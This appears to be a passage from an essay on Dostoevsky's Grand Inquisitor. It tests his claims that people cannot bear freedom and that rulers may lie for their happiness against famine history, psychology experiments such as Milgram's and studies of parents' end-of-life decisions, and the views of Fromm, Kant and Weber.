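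Critics have found several exceptions to Sen's rule. The best known is the 1966–67 drought in the Indian state of Bihar, where the authorities declared a famine in April 1967. Myhrvold-Hanssen reports that the death rate, based on registered deaths, was 34 per cent higher that year than the next, and that in one survey people's intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. In the worst areas, labourers were eating 1,210 calories and cultivators 1,840. He also complains that Sen never formally defines famine, which makes it hard to settle whether Bihar counts.

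The word "democracy" causes similar trouble. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on a blog by academics, quotes a version of the claim in which Sen says "functioning democracy". A defender of the rule can then say that any democracy with a famine wasn't functioning. The post also gives Kenya as an example of a country that had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy.

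In most of the exceptions, the people who starved had little political power. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* cites Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer's explanation for Bihar, where the press reported the problem widely but the victims were too few and had too little political influence to make the government act. Myhrvold-Hanssen describes a severe famine in southern Sudan in 1986–89, when the country had competitive elections and a free press, but southerners had too few seats in parliament and the newspapers largely ignored them. In north-eastern Nigeria, according to the World Peace Foundation, ethnic minorities lacked effective representation, and a late response led to thousands of preventable deaths. The foundation also notes that 17 of the 22 famines it counted took place during conflicts. The Inquisitor could cite that figure in support of his argument, since he promises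 to end war.

Malawi's 2002 famine is an exception to this pattern. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, finds that the country had a free press and that its government paid close attention to food supplies. He blames the country's worsening relations with foreign donors when it especially needed them.

These cases show that elections and a free press don't guarantee that everyone eats. But they give the Inquisitor little support, because his argument requires free countries to be unable to feed their people. Sen cites Botswana and Zimbabwe as poor democracies that avoided famine despite terrible droughts in the early 1980s. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today* notes that some exceptions are debatable but concludes that the historical record supports Sen's main idea. It cites Plümper and Neumayer's finding that fewer people die in famines where institutions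 are democratic, and that food aid saves more lives there. If people in Bihar and southern Sudan starved because they had too little say in government, taking away the say they had would be unlikely to help them.

The Inquisitor could find better evidence in ordinary hunger. Myhrvold-Hanssen reported in 2003 that 53 per cent of Indian children under five were malnourished, after more than fifty years of democracy. He thinks newspapers neglect this hunger because it changes little from year to year and so isn't news. The Inquisitor said that free people would never be able to share, and many Indians in 2003 could reasonably have agreed with him.

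But Kerala, one of the poorest Indian states, did much better than the rest. Its elected governments redistributed land and taught most people to read, and by 1981 women's life expectancy there was 67.6 years, compared with 52.1 in India as a whole. Kerala's voters could also remove their government, while the people in the Inquisitor's world would have no way to remove the guardians. In 2001 the voters turned out the coalition responsible for the reforms, leaving it with 40 of the 140 seats.

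## How are miracle, mystery and authority supposed to keep people content?

The Inquisitor tells Christ that only miracle, mystery and authority can hold people's consciences captive "for their happiness", and that Christ rejected all three. His plan needs subjects who are glad to obey, because a hundred thousand guardians could not stand over thousands of millions of unhappy people day and night. He expects no one to want to remove the guardians.

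### Matching the powers to the temptations

The three powers do not match the three temptations one to one, though readers often pair them in order: miracle with bread, mystery with the temple, and authority with the kingdoms of the world. Turning stones into bread would be a miracle, but the Inquisitor names the three powers after he has finished with bread, and he discusses miracle when he comes to the leap from the temple. Mystery has no temptation of its own and comes up when he asks whether Christ came only for a chosen few.

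| Power | Where it comes up | What people want | What they stop doing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miracle | The leap from the temple (and, in effect, the bread) | Proof | Making up their own minds about whom to follow |
| Mystery | The question about Christ's chosen few | A settled answer | Working out what is right |
| Authority | The kingdoms of the world | Unity with everyone else | Comparing their beliefs with other people's |

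A crowd that saw angels catch Christ in mid-air could have decided to follow him without thinking hard. The Inquisitor says that few people can "cling only to the free verdict of the heart" at the worst moments of their lives, and that people will look for miracles in witchcraft if nobody offers them one. But a miracle proves only that someone has power. A powerful person might still give terrible advice, so the Inquisitor needs something else to make people accept his instructions.

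The Inquisitor relies on mystery, which people must follow blindly, "even against their conscience". Suppose a priest tells a man to denounce his brother for heresy, and the man feels that this would be wrong. If the priest gave a reason, the man could think about it and perhaps reject it. Instead the priest says that God's purposes are beyond them both. The man's feeling is then ignored or held against him as pride. The Inquisitor justifies this by saying that Christ's preference for the strong is also a mystery, so the Church has "a right to preach a mystery" too. This is a poor excuse, because a puzzling doctrine doesn't entitle anyone to make up another one, and he knows that his own is false.

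Authority means the sword of Caesar, which the Inquisitor says the Church took from the devil eight centuries earlier, probably thinking of the lands the popes acquired in the eighth century. One ruler over the whole world would end rival faiths and unite people in the single "ant-heap" the Inquisitor thinks they long for. A kind and honest neighbour of another religion could, without saying a word, make a woman wonder whether her own faith is right. In the ant-heap all her neighbours would worship as she does, so she would have little occasion to wonder.

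### Why bread is not enough

The devil promised that if Christ made bread, mankind would run after him "like a flock of sheep". The Inquisitor partly agrees, since he expects starving people to beg the Church to enslave and feed them. But he concedes to Christ that people also need something to live for, and that without it they would rather die, even with "bread in abundance". A ruler who offers only food can therefore lose his people to a rival who offers a purpose. Hunger strikers give up food for a cause, and the Inquisitor did something similar when he lived on roots and locusts in the desert.

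The Inquisitor exaggerates people's need to know what life is for, since plenty of them never settle the question and live quite cheerfully. But his belief in that need explains his objection to the socialists. He predicts that they will fight the Church under the slogan "Feed men, and then ask of them virtue!" and build a new tower of Babel. Dostoevsky equates this tower with the future kingdom of socialism in his letter of 11 June 1879, printed in the literary quarterly VQR. The Inquisitor says the socialists will fail to produce the bread. By his own argument, though, they would lose people even if they succeeded, because someone else would tell the well-fed what to live for. He thinks a ruler must control both people's consciences and their bread.

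### Life under the guardians

In the Standard Ebooks text of the chapter, the Inquisitor begins describing the finished regime with bread. The guardians will take the bread that people have made and hand it back to them. Everyone will see that this is no miracle, but they will be more grateful for getting the bread from the guardians than for the bread itself, because they will remember that when they were free, their bread "turned to stones in their hands".

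The people's gratitude to the guardians depends on memory. People who have lived through a famine might well be thankful to get their own loaf back, but their grandchildren, who have never gone hungry, might ask what the guardians contribute. The guardians would have to keep telling them how dreadful freedom was, and the grandchildren would have no way to check. Handing out the bread also gives the guardians a hold over doubters. A baker who keeps his own bread can quarrel with his priest and still eat, but if the priest distributes the bread, the baker risks going hungry by quarrelling.

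The guardians will also allow people to sin, and will promise to take the punishment themselves. A man who lies awake because he deceived his wife is judging himself, and the Inquisitor wants to end this kind of suffering. He says every sin will be forgiven "if it is done with our permission". Under this rule, permission alone decides whether a man should be ashamed, whether he is taking a mistress or going home to his wife. People brought up this way would soon stop seeing any difference between what is wrong and what the guardians forbid.

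The indulgences that Martin Luther attacked in 1517, at least in official teaching, only reduced the penalties for sins people had already repented of, whereas the Inquisitor gives permission to sin in advance. He also expects nothing after death, so he sees no risk in promising to bear people's punishments there.

The Inquisitor expects people to bring the guardians their most painful secrets, and the guardians "shall have an answer for all". This will relieve people of the agony of deciding and keep the guardians well informed. The guardians will also decide, according to how obedient people are, who may live with a wife or mistress and who may have children. A couple who want a baby will therefore have reason to please the guardians, who will judge them by what they confess. The Inquisitor assumes that people will tell everything because confessing is such a relief. That may be true of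 a lonely man with a bad conscience, but a couple who have waited three years for permission to have a child would probably leave out anything that might count against them.

Controlling families also helps the guardians control what people live for. Many people live for their children, a purpose no ruler gave them, but if they need a licence to have children, even that purpose comes from the guardians. After work, children's songs and innocent dances will fill the hours when people might otherwise start talking about how they are governed. Mustapha Mond, a ruler in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, uses drugs and conditioning to much the same end.

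The Inquisitor doesn't think people will feel they have lost anything. He says that in his own day they are "more persuaded than ever that they have perfect freedom", although they have handed it to the Church. Ivan tells Alyosha that the Inquisitor means this seriously. A man who goes to confession willingly and gladly does what he is told there will not feel like a prisoner, so he is unlikely to try to escape.

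### The triad as a political technology

In *El Gran Inquisidor de F. Dostoievsky como El Soberano de C. Schmitt*, Prigorian (2026) compares the Inquisitor with the German jurist Carl Schmitt's sovereign. She calls miracle, mystery and authority a political technology, meaning a set of connected techniques for controlling a community. In her reading, miracle is the handing out of bread, with security and social control, in exchange for people's freedom. Mystery is the official truth about what is good and who is a traitor. Authority is the person everyone worships, who hands out both the bread and the truth and relieves people of responsibility for what they do.

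Her account fits the Inquisitor's regime better than it fits the order of his speech. He says that people will see there is no miracle in the bread, but he also says it will seem to them as if stones had turned into bread. She explains convincingly how the parts support one another. People accept the official truth more easily from the ruler who feeds them, and they put up with his control of the food because part of that truth is that he loves them.

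Prigorian concludes that the whole system exists to preserve power for its own sake, and that the Inquisitor has become its chief prisoner, unable to let Christ stay in his city even though Christ is the one person he can talk to honestly. Ivan would reject the claim about power, because he believes in a ruler who gets only sorrow from it. The methods don't settle which of them is right, because a cynical cardinal would distribute the bread, hear the confessions and refuse the licences in the same way, and the people under him could not tell him from a sorrowful one.

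### Why does he still burn people?

If miracle, mystery and authority worked as well as the Inquisitor claims, he would not need to burn heretics in Seville every day. His excuse is that the work has only begun. He says people are "everywhere now rebelling against our power" but will one day stop. Yet earlier in the same speech he tells Christ that the struggle with freedom is "ended and over for good", and the daily burnings suggest that he doesn't believe this.

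Prigorian thinks the Inquisitor relies more on seduction than on force, and reserves burning for the few who will never accept the bargain. That would make force a permanent but minor part of the system, but it may be a bigger part than she allows, because miracle, mystery and authority need protecting. If one heretic lives peacefully in Seville, everyone who knows him can see that people disagree about God without anything terrible happening to them. Ivan also mentions a new heresy in northern Germany, evidently Luther's, whose followers deny miracles. He doesn't say whether any of the people burned in Seville belonged to it, but anyone who persuades others that the miracles are false takes away the proof those people relied on.

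The burnings also affect the people who watch them. The Inquisitor counts on the crowd to help burn Christ, and people who have helped to burn a man have a strong motive to go on believing that he deserved it.

Christ's arrest is the only point in the story where the Inquisitor's power is tested against a real miracle. The crowd has just seen Christ raise a dead child, yet it bows to the Inquisitor, who has performed no miracle, so people do not simply follow whoever gives them proof. The Inquisitor could say this shows that authority is stronger than miracle, but after years of daily burnings it is hard to tell whether the crowd accepts his authority or is just afraid of him.

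### The wine at Cana

The Inquisitor also sees the child raised from the dead, and it doesn't change his mind. He resembles the realist Dostoyevsky's narrator describes early in the novel, who, if he doesn't believe, would rather doubt his own senses than admit a miracle. The narrator adds that when a realist does believe, he accepts miracles because he already has faith.

Frederick Buechner's *No Miracle Happens* recounts how the monks in the novel wait for a miracle after Zosima dies, such as the scent of roses, but his body begins to stink. Alyosha nearly gives up his faith. That night he kneels by the coffin and dozes while a monk reads from John's Gospel about the wedding at Cana, where Jesus turns water into wine after the supply runs out. In Standard Ebooks' *Cana of Galilee*, Alyosha reflects that Christ "worked His first miracle to help men's gladness". The guests are poor, they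 don't have to believe anything before drinking, and even the man in charge of the feast doesn't know where the wine came from. The guardians, by contrast, take people's own bread and return it so that everyone will know whom to thank.

Dostoevsky gets this contrast partly by ending the reading from John early. Cassedy (2009), in *Who Says Miracles Can’t Be the Basis for Faith?*, points out that it stops at verse 10, just before Jesus reveals his glory through the miracle and his disciples believe in him. The verbs in verse 11 put the miracle before the belief in both the Greek and the Russian. Cassedy finds the same order elsewhere in John. An official from Capernaum and his whole household believe when he learns that his son recovered at the very hour Jesus said he would live. John also says he wrote down the miracles so that his readers would believe. Cassedy concludes that the Gospels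 don't support the idea, shared by Ivan and the Inquisitor, that true faith has to be a free choice made without proof.

One of his examples is wrong. He says the Inquisitor altered the scene at the cross by having the mockers promise to believe if Jesus came down. The passers-by in Matthew 27:40 don't promise this, but the chief priests do in 27:42.

The missing verse at Cana supports the Inquisitor's claim that people come to believe after a miracle, but it doesn't show that the miracle took away their freedom. Peter, who follows Jesus from the beginning of John's Gospel, later denies three times that he knows him. Judas, one of the twelve, sees the miracles and still betrays him.

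## Is it true that most people cannot bear freedom of conscience?

The Inquisitor treats human weakness as something any honest observer can see, and his complaints about happiness and fairness both depend on it. His only evidence is what he has seen in his ninety years. D. H. Lawrence thought modern crowds proved the Inquisitor right, and Mustapha Mond in *Brave New World* cites an experiment on Cyprus that Huxley invented. Psychologists have run real experiments on parts of the claim, and some of the results fit the Inquisitor's view quite well.

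### Four claims in one

The Inquisitor treats four claims about people as one. He says that moral choice is painful, that people choose badly, that they would gladly hand the choice to someone else, and that they are by nature unable to handle it.

Suppose a woman finds out that her brother has been stealing from their elderly mother. She may lie awake for a week wondering whether to go to the police, wish the whole time that somebody would decide for her, and later regret her decision. This doesn't show that she is incapable of deciding, since she did decide, and she may decide better next time.

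The Inquisitor needs the claim about pain, but he also has to show that choosing hurts more than living under the guardians would, because people put up with a good deal of pain for things they value. He needs the claim about bad choices mainly for his complaint that freedom threatens peace, since he thinks free people end up killing each other over religion. If people were willing to give up their freedom, they would welcome the guardians. In the CCEL text he says that man is "tormented by no greater anxiety than to find someone quickly" who will take over his freedom. But he doesn't need the claim about willingness, because he means to rule people whether they are willing or not.

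The Inquisitor's argument depends on the claim that most people are by nature too weak to bear freedom of conscience, since a weakness they could outgrow would give nobody a reason to guard them forever.

### Parents of dying newborns

The best evidence that moral choice is painful comes from parents who had to decide whether to let a baby die. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, analysed interviews with nine American and ten French parents whose newborns had died after a decision to limit life support. The American parents made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors made it and assumed the parents' consent.

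The American parents seemed to be suffering more. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." Another kept asking herself "what if, what if?" None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and one said she had nothing to regret because she hadn't decided anything. *Autonomy Gone Awry* (Orfali and Gordon, 2004) had already found in a larger group that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with a death.

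The French doctors took a terrible decision on themselves for these parents, roughly as the guardians promise to do for everyone. But nineteen interviews can't show that this is why the French parents coped better. The French hospitals also gave parents more continuous care, with fewer staff changes, and people in the two countries may differ in how much they trust doctors.

Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with students at Cornell University. In the first, 177 students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Some had to choose between continuing treatment and withdrawing it. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and decided to withdraw treatment. A third group read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment, but nothing about the alternative. The researchers left out the choosers who had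 continued treatment, so Julie died in every case compared.

On a scale from 1 to 9, the choosers rated their negative feelings at 7.35 on average, and the students whose doctors had explained and then decided rated theirs at 6.61. Choosing did feel worse, but by less than one point, and both groups felt very bad on average. The students who knew only the doctors' decision averaged 7.53, about the same as the choosers. This is a problem for the Inquisitor, who plans to settle people's hardest questions while hiding his reasons from them.

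The answers about who should decide fit the Inquisitor's argument less well. The students who had to choose hated it, rating it 1.60 out of 9, but their wish to have left the decision to the doctors averaged only 2.74. The students whose doctors had explained and decided wanted more strongly to have made the decision themselves, averaging 4.76. In the two later experiments, the students who hadn't chosen rated their wish to decide for themselves at 5.94 and 6.78. People who longed to hand over their freedom would have given the opposite answers. These students were only imagining a tragedy, for extra course credit, but the real parents were just as torn. One French mother said she preferred the doctors to decide, and also that they shouldn't be the only people to decide.

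The third experiment suggests a much milder remedy than the Inquisitor's. Some students read that the doctors saw no option but to withdraw treatment, although the parents still had to decide. These students felt no worse than those who read that the doctors had decided (6.81 against 6.89). A clear recommendation seems to have removed the extra pain of choosing while leaving them the choice.

### What parents say years later

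The American and French parents talked to interviewers within months of their child's death. For *Living with a Crucial Decision*, Caeymaex, Speranza and colleagues (2011) questioned 164 French parents nearly three years after the death. Of the 78 they met in person, 31 said they had shared the decision with the doctors, 18 said the doctors had made it, and six said they had made it alone. The other 23 said the child had died without any decision.

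Most of the parents whose doctors had decided felt positive about it, and some were relieved. Most of those who had decided alone felt abandoned. One father said the staff had "left us really completely alone". Caeymaex and colleagues advise against leaving such decisions entirely to parents, which supports the Inquisitor's argument. But the parents who had shared the decision were the happiest with how it was made. *Perceived role in end-of-life decision making in the NICU*, based on the same kind of interview with 78 parents, reports that those who had shared the decision also scored lower on a grief questionnaire than all the others, including those whose doctors had decided. The difference was only just statistically significant, and doctors may find it easier to share decisions with parents who are already coping well.

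*Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 studies of parents and newborns, and found that most parents want to take an active part and also want the doctors to make a clear recommendation. None of the studies offered parents the Inquisitor's two options, deciding alone or knowing nothing. Parents tend to leave emergency surgery and breathing tubes to the doctors, but prefer to decide for themselves about feeding and holding the baby. A decision's urgency and technical difficulty seem to be better predictors of how much control parents want than demographic differences are. A parent who hands over one decision may want to make the next, so the wish to give up a decision is weak evidence about that parent's nature.

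One of the British studies in the review does fit the Inquisitor's picture. About 70 per cent of 154 parents believed they had made an informed choice about their newborn's blood test, and about 40 per cent didn't think the test was optional, so at least one parent in ten must have believed both. The Inquisitor says his subjects think they are perfectly free, and here a hospital routine unintentionally produced the same mistake on a small scale. But people who don't know they can refuse haven't willingly given up their freedom.

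Recent studies of other families are mixed. In *Decision Making in Pediatric Heart Failure and Transplant* (2025), most parents wanted full responsibility for deciding whether their child should have a heart pump or a transplant, and very few wanted the medical team to decide. Perhaps they wanted this more readily because many saw only one acceptable answer, since the child would otherwise die. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* (2026) followed about 230 people making decisions for a relative with a severe brain injury. After one month 52 per cent regretted a decision, and after six months 36 per cent did. Anxiety fell from 94 to 56 per cent and depression from 87 to 40 per cent. Much of their distress must also have come from the injury, and the study had no comparison group of families whose doctors had made all the decisions.

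*Decision vacuum and prepared delegation in cancer end-of-life decision-making*, a 2026 review, mentions a compromise doctors have worked out called "informed assent", in which they take responsibility for a decision and explain it, and the family can object. Informed assent reduced the burden on relatives who had to agree not to resuscitate a patient. The Inquisitor could offer his people something similar if he were willing to tell them what he was doing and let them say no.

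### Jam, chocolates and conscience

Writers who say that people have too much freedom often cite a shopping experiment. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported on a jam-tasting stall in a Californian grocery shop. Of the people who stopped at the stall, 30 per cent bought a jam when it offered six kinds, but only 3 per cent did when it offered 24. Psychologists call this effect "choice overload".

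The effect has proved hard to repeat. Collins reports in *Not the jam study again* that researchers who tried the jam experiment in an upmarket German supermarket found no effect, and nor did others who used chocolates or jelly beans. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of offering more options was almost exactly zero, though it varied a lot between experiments.

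A later meta-analysis, *Choice overload*, covers 99 observations and 7,202 people and explains some of the variation. More options cause trouble when the options are complicated, the task is difficult, or people aren't sure what they like. The effect also depends on what people are trying to achieve by choosing. So choice overload occurs in some circumstances but isn't a general human trait.

None of this is much evidence about freedom of conscience, which doesn't depend on having many options. The American parents had only two options, and a third would hardly have made them feel better. A shopper can also leave without buying any jam. The most relevant finding, which The Psychologist reports from Scheibehenne's team, is that having to justify a choice was the only factor they tested that made the effect stronger. People do sometimes have to justify their moral choices, if only to themselves,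 so the Inquisitor might use this finding. He would still have to show that having to justify a choice has the same effect when the choice is whether to tell the truth.

### Happiness and felt freedom

National surveys cover far more people than the hospital studies, but they measure a vaguer kind of freedom. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries to rate from 1 to 10 how much free choice and control they feel they have over their lives. Inglehart and colleagues (2008), in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*, found that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. They think a major cause was a growing sense of free choice, produced by economic growth, democracy and tolerance. Inglehart also pointed out that the ten happiest countries included Denmark, Iceland, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Canada, all tolerant democracies.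 This would be surprising if deciding how to live made most people wretched.

The direction of cause is less certain. Happy people may feel more in control of their lives. In the same surveys, countries where people felt freer at the start did not become significantly happier afterwards than countries where they felt less free, according to the World Database of Happiness, a collection of research findings at Erasmus University Rotterdam.

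The Inquisitor could also object to the question. He says his subjects are convinced that they are free, so they would presumably give themselves a 9 or a 10. A high score shows that people like to feel free, which he has never denied, and a clever enough ruler might give them the feeling without the freedom. But the tolerant democracies near the top of the list do let people choose or leave a religion, so the feeling there isn't an illusion. At most, he could claim that he can make people just as happy by deceiving them.

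The Inquisitor would find more support in Inglehart's remarks about poor countries, where happiness is linked to religion, national pride and solidarity within the group. Inglehart says free choice matters most once people are economically secure. The Inquisitor says roughly the same of hungry people who long to worship together. But if people want freedom more as they grow richer, their wish to do without it isn't fixed by nature, and feeding them would eventually make them harder to rule.

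### Obeying the man in the lab coat

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s tested conscience much more directly than surveys or experiments with jam do. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes 40 men from the New Haven area who thought they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter told each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, 15 volts stronger each time. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 went on to the last switch, at 450 volts.

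Many of these men plainly thought that what they were doing was wrong. They sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, and then pressed the next switch. The Inquisitor could say, correctly in the case of the 26 who obeyed to the end, that they chose badly and let somebody else be their conscience.

But the proportion depended heavily on the situation. When Milgram seated the volunteer beside two accomplices who posed as fellow "teachers" and refused to go on, only four of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants and found that most stopped at some point, while 43.6 per cent obeyed to the last switch.

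Researchers in several countries repeated Milgram's full experiment in the 1970s, but recent replications stop at about 150 volts because the full version is so distressing. Jerry Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, found that 28 of 40 Americans were ready to go beyond that point, compared with 33 of 40 in the matching version of Milgram's experiment. In 2017 Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported that 72 of 80 people in Poland pressed all ten buttons they were asked to press. Many participants were still willing to obey, then, but nobody knows how many would have continued to 450 volts.

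*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry et al., 2020) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were hurting somebody gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts, so some of the obedience came from people who suspected a trick. In the study by Burger and colleagues, nobody obeyed the experimenter's most direct order, "You have no other choice, you must go on". The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher conclude that Milgram's volunteers were helping with a scientific project they believed in rather than surrendering to authority as such. That explanation would also fit the Inquisitor's subjects, who obey because they believe they are serving Christ.

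Even on the gloomiest reading, the experiments weaken the Inquisitor's case for his remedy. The obedient men handed over a moral decision, as he recommends, and were miserable while they did it. He could reply that they suffered only because they still had some conscience, which his guardians would remove. But the 14 men who stopped before the end did so because of their conscience, and somebody has to be able to refuse when the person giving the orders is wrong.

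### Fromm's escape from freedom

The best-known psychological version of the Inquisitor's claim is *Escape from Freedom* (1941), by Erich Fromm, a German psychoanalyst who had emigrated to the United States. Fromm wanted to explain why millions of Germans were eager to give up their freedom to Hitler, and he quotes the Inquisitor's line about man's need to find someone to take the gift of freedom from him.

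According to Fromm, a person in the Middle Ages had little freedom but knew his place in his village, his guild and the Church. The Reformation and capitalism broke those ties. People gained what Fromm calls "freedom from" outside control, without gaining the "freedom to" develop their own abilities through love and work. They felt alone, insignificant and full of doubt. Some people escape these feelings by submitting to a powerful leader or by dominating weaker people, which Fromm thinks come from the same need. Some want to destroy whatever makes them feel powerless. Most people in modern democracies, he says, become what others expect them to be and mistake other people's opinions for their own.

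Fromm therefore accepts that freedom hurts and that many people would like to be rid of it, but he doesn't think they are like this by nature. An office worker in Berlin who lost his savings in the inflation of 1923 and his job in the slump had particular reasons to feel helpless, and Fromm thinks a society that gave him security and meaningful work would remove most of them. His remedy is a fuller kind of freedom. He thinks submission fails because a man who loses himself in a leader stays just as weak and comes to resent the leader he depends on.

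His book is an interpretation of history supported by his experience with patients, and it is hard to test. It explains the Nazis' supporters better than it explains everyone else. Germany in July 1932, with around six million unemployed, is about the most favourable case for the Inquisitor's argument, yet most voters chose other parties. The Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote, their best result in a free election, and some of their voters wanted jobs or revenge for the First World War rather than an escape from freedom.

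### Kant on guardians

Nearly a century before Dostoevsky's novel, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant described people like the Inquisitor's and blamed their guardians for their condition. His essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) defines enlightenment as a person's emergence from immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without somebody else's guidance. In the translation on GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, Kant says that laziness and cowardice keep most people under guardians all their lives, and that it is "so easy not to be of age". He imagines a man who has a book to understand for him, a doctor to choose his diet and "a pastor who has a conscience for me", which is the service the Inquisitor offers.

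Kant says the guardians bring people to this state by first making their "domestic livestock" stupid and stopping them from taking a single step outside the go-cart, a wheeled frame in which children learned to walk. Then they warn them of the danger of walking alone. Kant thinks the danger isn't very great, because people would learn to walk after falling a few times, but one bad fall frightens most of them out of trying again. By then a man has grown fond of his immaturity, and "for the time being" he really cannot use his own understanding, because nobody has ever let him try.

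Kant agrees with nearly everything the Inquisitor says about how people behave. They are afraid of deciding, they do it badly, and they like having someone do it for them. But Kant disagrees about the cause. He thinks that nature released adults from guidance long ago, and that their incapacity is a habit. The same process happens on a small scale when a capable elderly man stops cooking because his daughter always does it for him, and she then says he can't be trusted with the stove.

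Kant doesn't prove his side either. He is sure that people would learn to think for themselves, but he reports no trial in which they did. The laziness and cowardice he blames could be as natural as the weakness the Inquisitor describes, in which case removing the guardians might not help much. Making one's own choices can also hurt more than Kant suggests. Some of the parents who decided to let their child die were still blaming themselves years later, and no amount of practice would have made that decision easy.

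Still, the Inquisitor has the harder case to prove. He has spent his life among people whose priests told them what to believe from childhood and who knew they could be burned for disagreeing. If they are timid and obedient, the cause could be their nature or their training. To tell which, he would need to look at ordinary people who grew up deciding such things for themselves, and he has never allowed any in Seville. Kant's side needs to show only that many ordinary people manage their consciences well after a free upbringing. That would be enough to show that nature doesn't prevent it, however much help they had from parents and schools.

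The Inquisitor's methods also bias his evidence. His courts find and burn people who refuse to give up their beliefs even to save their lives. After years of this, an unusually large share of the people left in the city will be those who gave in, and he treats them as a fair sample of mankind.

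## Can rulers be justified in keeping a secret for the happiness of the ruled?

Even if most people were as weak as the Inquisitor thinks, he would still have to justify lying to them. He thinks people couldn't be happy if they knew what their rulers really believe, so the rulers must hide it.

### What the guardians hide

In Dostoyevsky's scene, Alyosha guesses the secret when he loses his temper and says that the Inquisitors have no great mysteries, "perhaps nothing but Atheism", and that Ivan's old man simply doesn't believe in God. "At last you have guessed it," says Ivan. The Inquisitors believe that nothing but death awaits anyone, but they will promise everyone else "heaven and eternity".

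The happiness the guardians offer depends on this promise. A man can sin with their permission and sleep soundly only if he thinks God will let the guardians take his punishment. A mother whose child has died can be cheerful again because she expects to see the child in heaven. If they learned what the guardians think, the man would have to judge himself again, and the mother would lose the hope of seeing her child.

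Ivan describes the lie more harshly than the Inquisitor does. He says the Inquisitor has to "lead men consciously to death and destruction" and deceive them so that they feel happy on the way. But if there is no afterlife, people will die whoever leads them, and the lie changes only how they feel beforehand. Similarly, a pilot who knew that his plane was about to crash might tell the passengers to expect a smooth landing. Some would prefer that, but others would want to know so that they could ring their families.

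### Why it matters that the guardians suffer

Because the guardians alone will be unhappy, the Inquisitor can claim that they are sacrificing their own happiness for everyone else's. If they enjoyed ruling, their plan would look like any other tyranny that claims a good purpose. In *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond makes a similar claim about giving up science in order to rule.

The Inquisitor says the guardians will be unhappy because they will have to lie and will bear "the curse of the knowledge of good and evil". Ivan adds the grief of a man who has wasted his life in the desert and lost his faith. But a cobbler who had stopped believing in God might feel the same grief without ruling anyone or claiming any right to rule. Only the lying is clearly a burden that the guardians take on for other people.

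The guardians also get a lot in return. The Inquisitor expects people to see them as gods and adore them as saviours. They keep their own freedom of conscience, and he never wishes that somebody would take his away. Even a real sacrifice doesn't give anyone authority over the person it benefits. For example, a father who works nights to pay for his daughter's law degree doesn't gain the right to read her letters.

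The Inquisitor can also point to his suffering as evidence of good faith. Most people would trust a doctor who earns nothing from the pills she prescribes more than one who gets a commission, and a ruler whose low opinion of people brings him only misery seems to have no motive for inventing it. But he may still have a motive for holding on to it. He has lied for years and burned his neighbours because he thinks people are weak, and it would be terrible for him to find out that they could have managed with freedom.

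### One sincere man

Alyosha doesn't believe in these sufferers, and thinks that real Inquisitors want only power and "filthy earthly gain". At first Ivan asks only why there couldn't be one exception. Alyosha has no answer, and Ivan's claims grow. He says that one such man at the head of the Church would be enough to make a tragedy and to give the Church its leading idea. Soon he firmly believes that there has always been one, perhaps even among the popes, and he imagines a secret league of them. He doesn't name anybody, but says, "No doubt it is so, and so it must be indeed."

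Alyosha doesn't offer much evidence either. He knows the Jesuits mainly by their bad reputation, and he admits that Father Paissy, a learned monk at his monastery, once said something similar to what Ivan says. Even if Ivan is right and one sincere man leads the rest, that might well make a tragedy, but it wouldn't justify what the man does. Othello sincerely believes that justice requires him to kill Desdemona. A ruler's sincerity may be a reason to pity him or blame him less, but it doesn't make his policies any better for the people who live under them. The doctors who took a great deal of blood from George Washington on the day he died in 1799 were sincerely trying to save him.

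In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the sociologist Max Weber gives a reason to doubt that one man at the head decides very much. He says that anyone who wants to establish justice by force needs followers, and has to keep them loyal with victory, booty, power and the chance to take revenge on people they call heretics. What the leader achieves then depends on the followers' motives, which Weber thinks are mostly base. After they win, he says, they easily turn into "a quite common stratum of spoilsmen". So even under Ivan's martyr, an ordinary family in Seville would mostly have to deal with Alyosha's greedy Jesuits, and the officer who comes to arrest a heretic may want the heretic's house.

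Weber brings up the Inquisitor in the same lecture, when he discusses politicians who do wrong for good ends. He distinguishes an "ethic of ultimate ends", whose followers do what is right and leave the results to God, from an "ethic of responsibility", whose followers answer for the results they could have foreseen. He observes that people who preach love against violence often end up calling for one last violent act to end violence. He says German officers used to promise their men before every offensive that it would be the last. The Inquisitor similarly promises "the reign of peace and happiness" only after ages of confusion and cannibalism.

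The Inquisitor also partly resembles Weber's responsible politician, who takes people's ordinary failings into account. Weber accepts that such a politician may have to use dubious means, and says that no system of ethics can settle when a good end justifies them. He thinks anyone who uses force in politics makes a contract with "diabolical powers", and the Inquisitor says he has done something close to that.

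Weber's responsible politician treats the results of his actions as his own doing. Weber has no patience with politicians who call the world stupid and base and blame other people for what happens. The Inquisitor calls people weak and vile and blames Christ for their unhappiness. He dares Christ to judge him, but he keeps the people he rules from knowing enough to judge him themselves.

### Plato's noble lie

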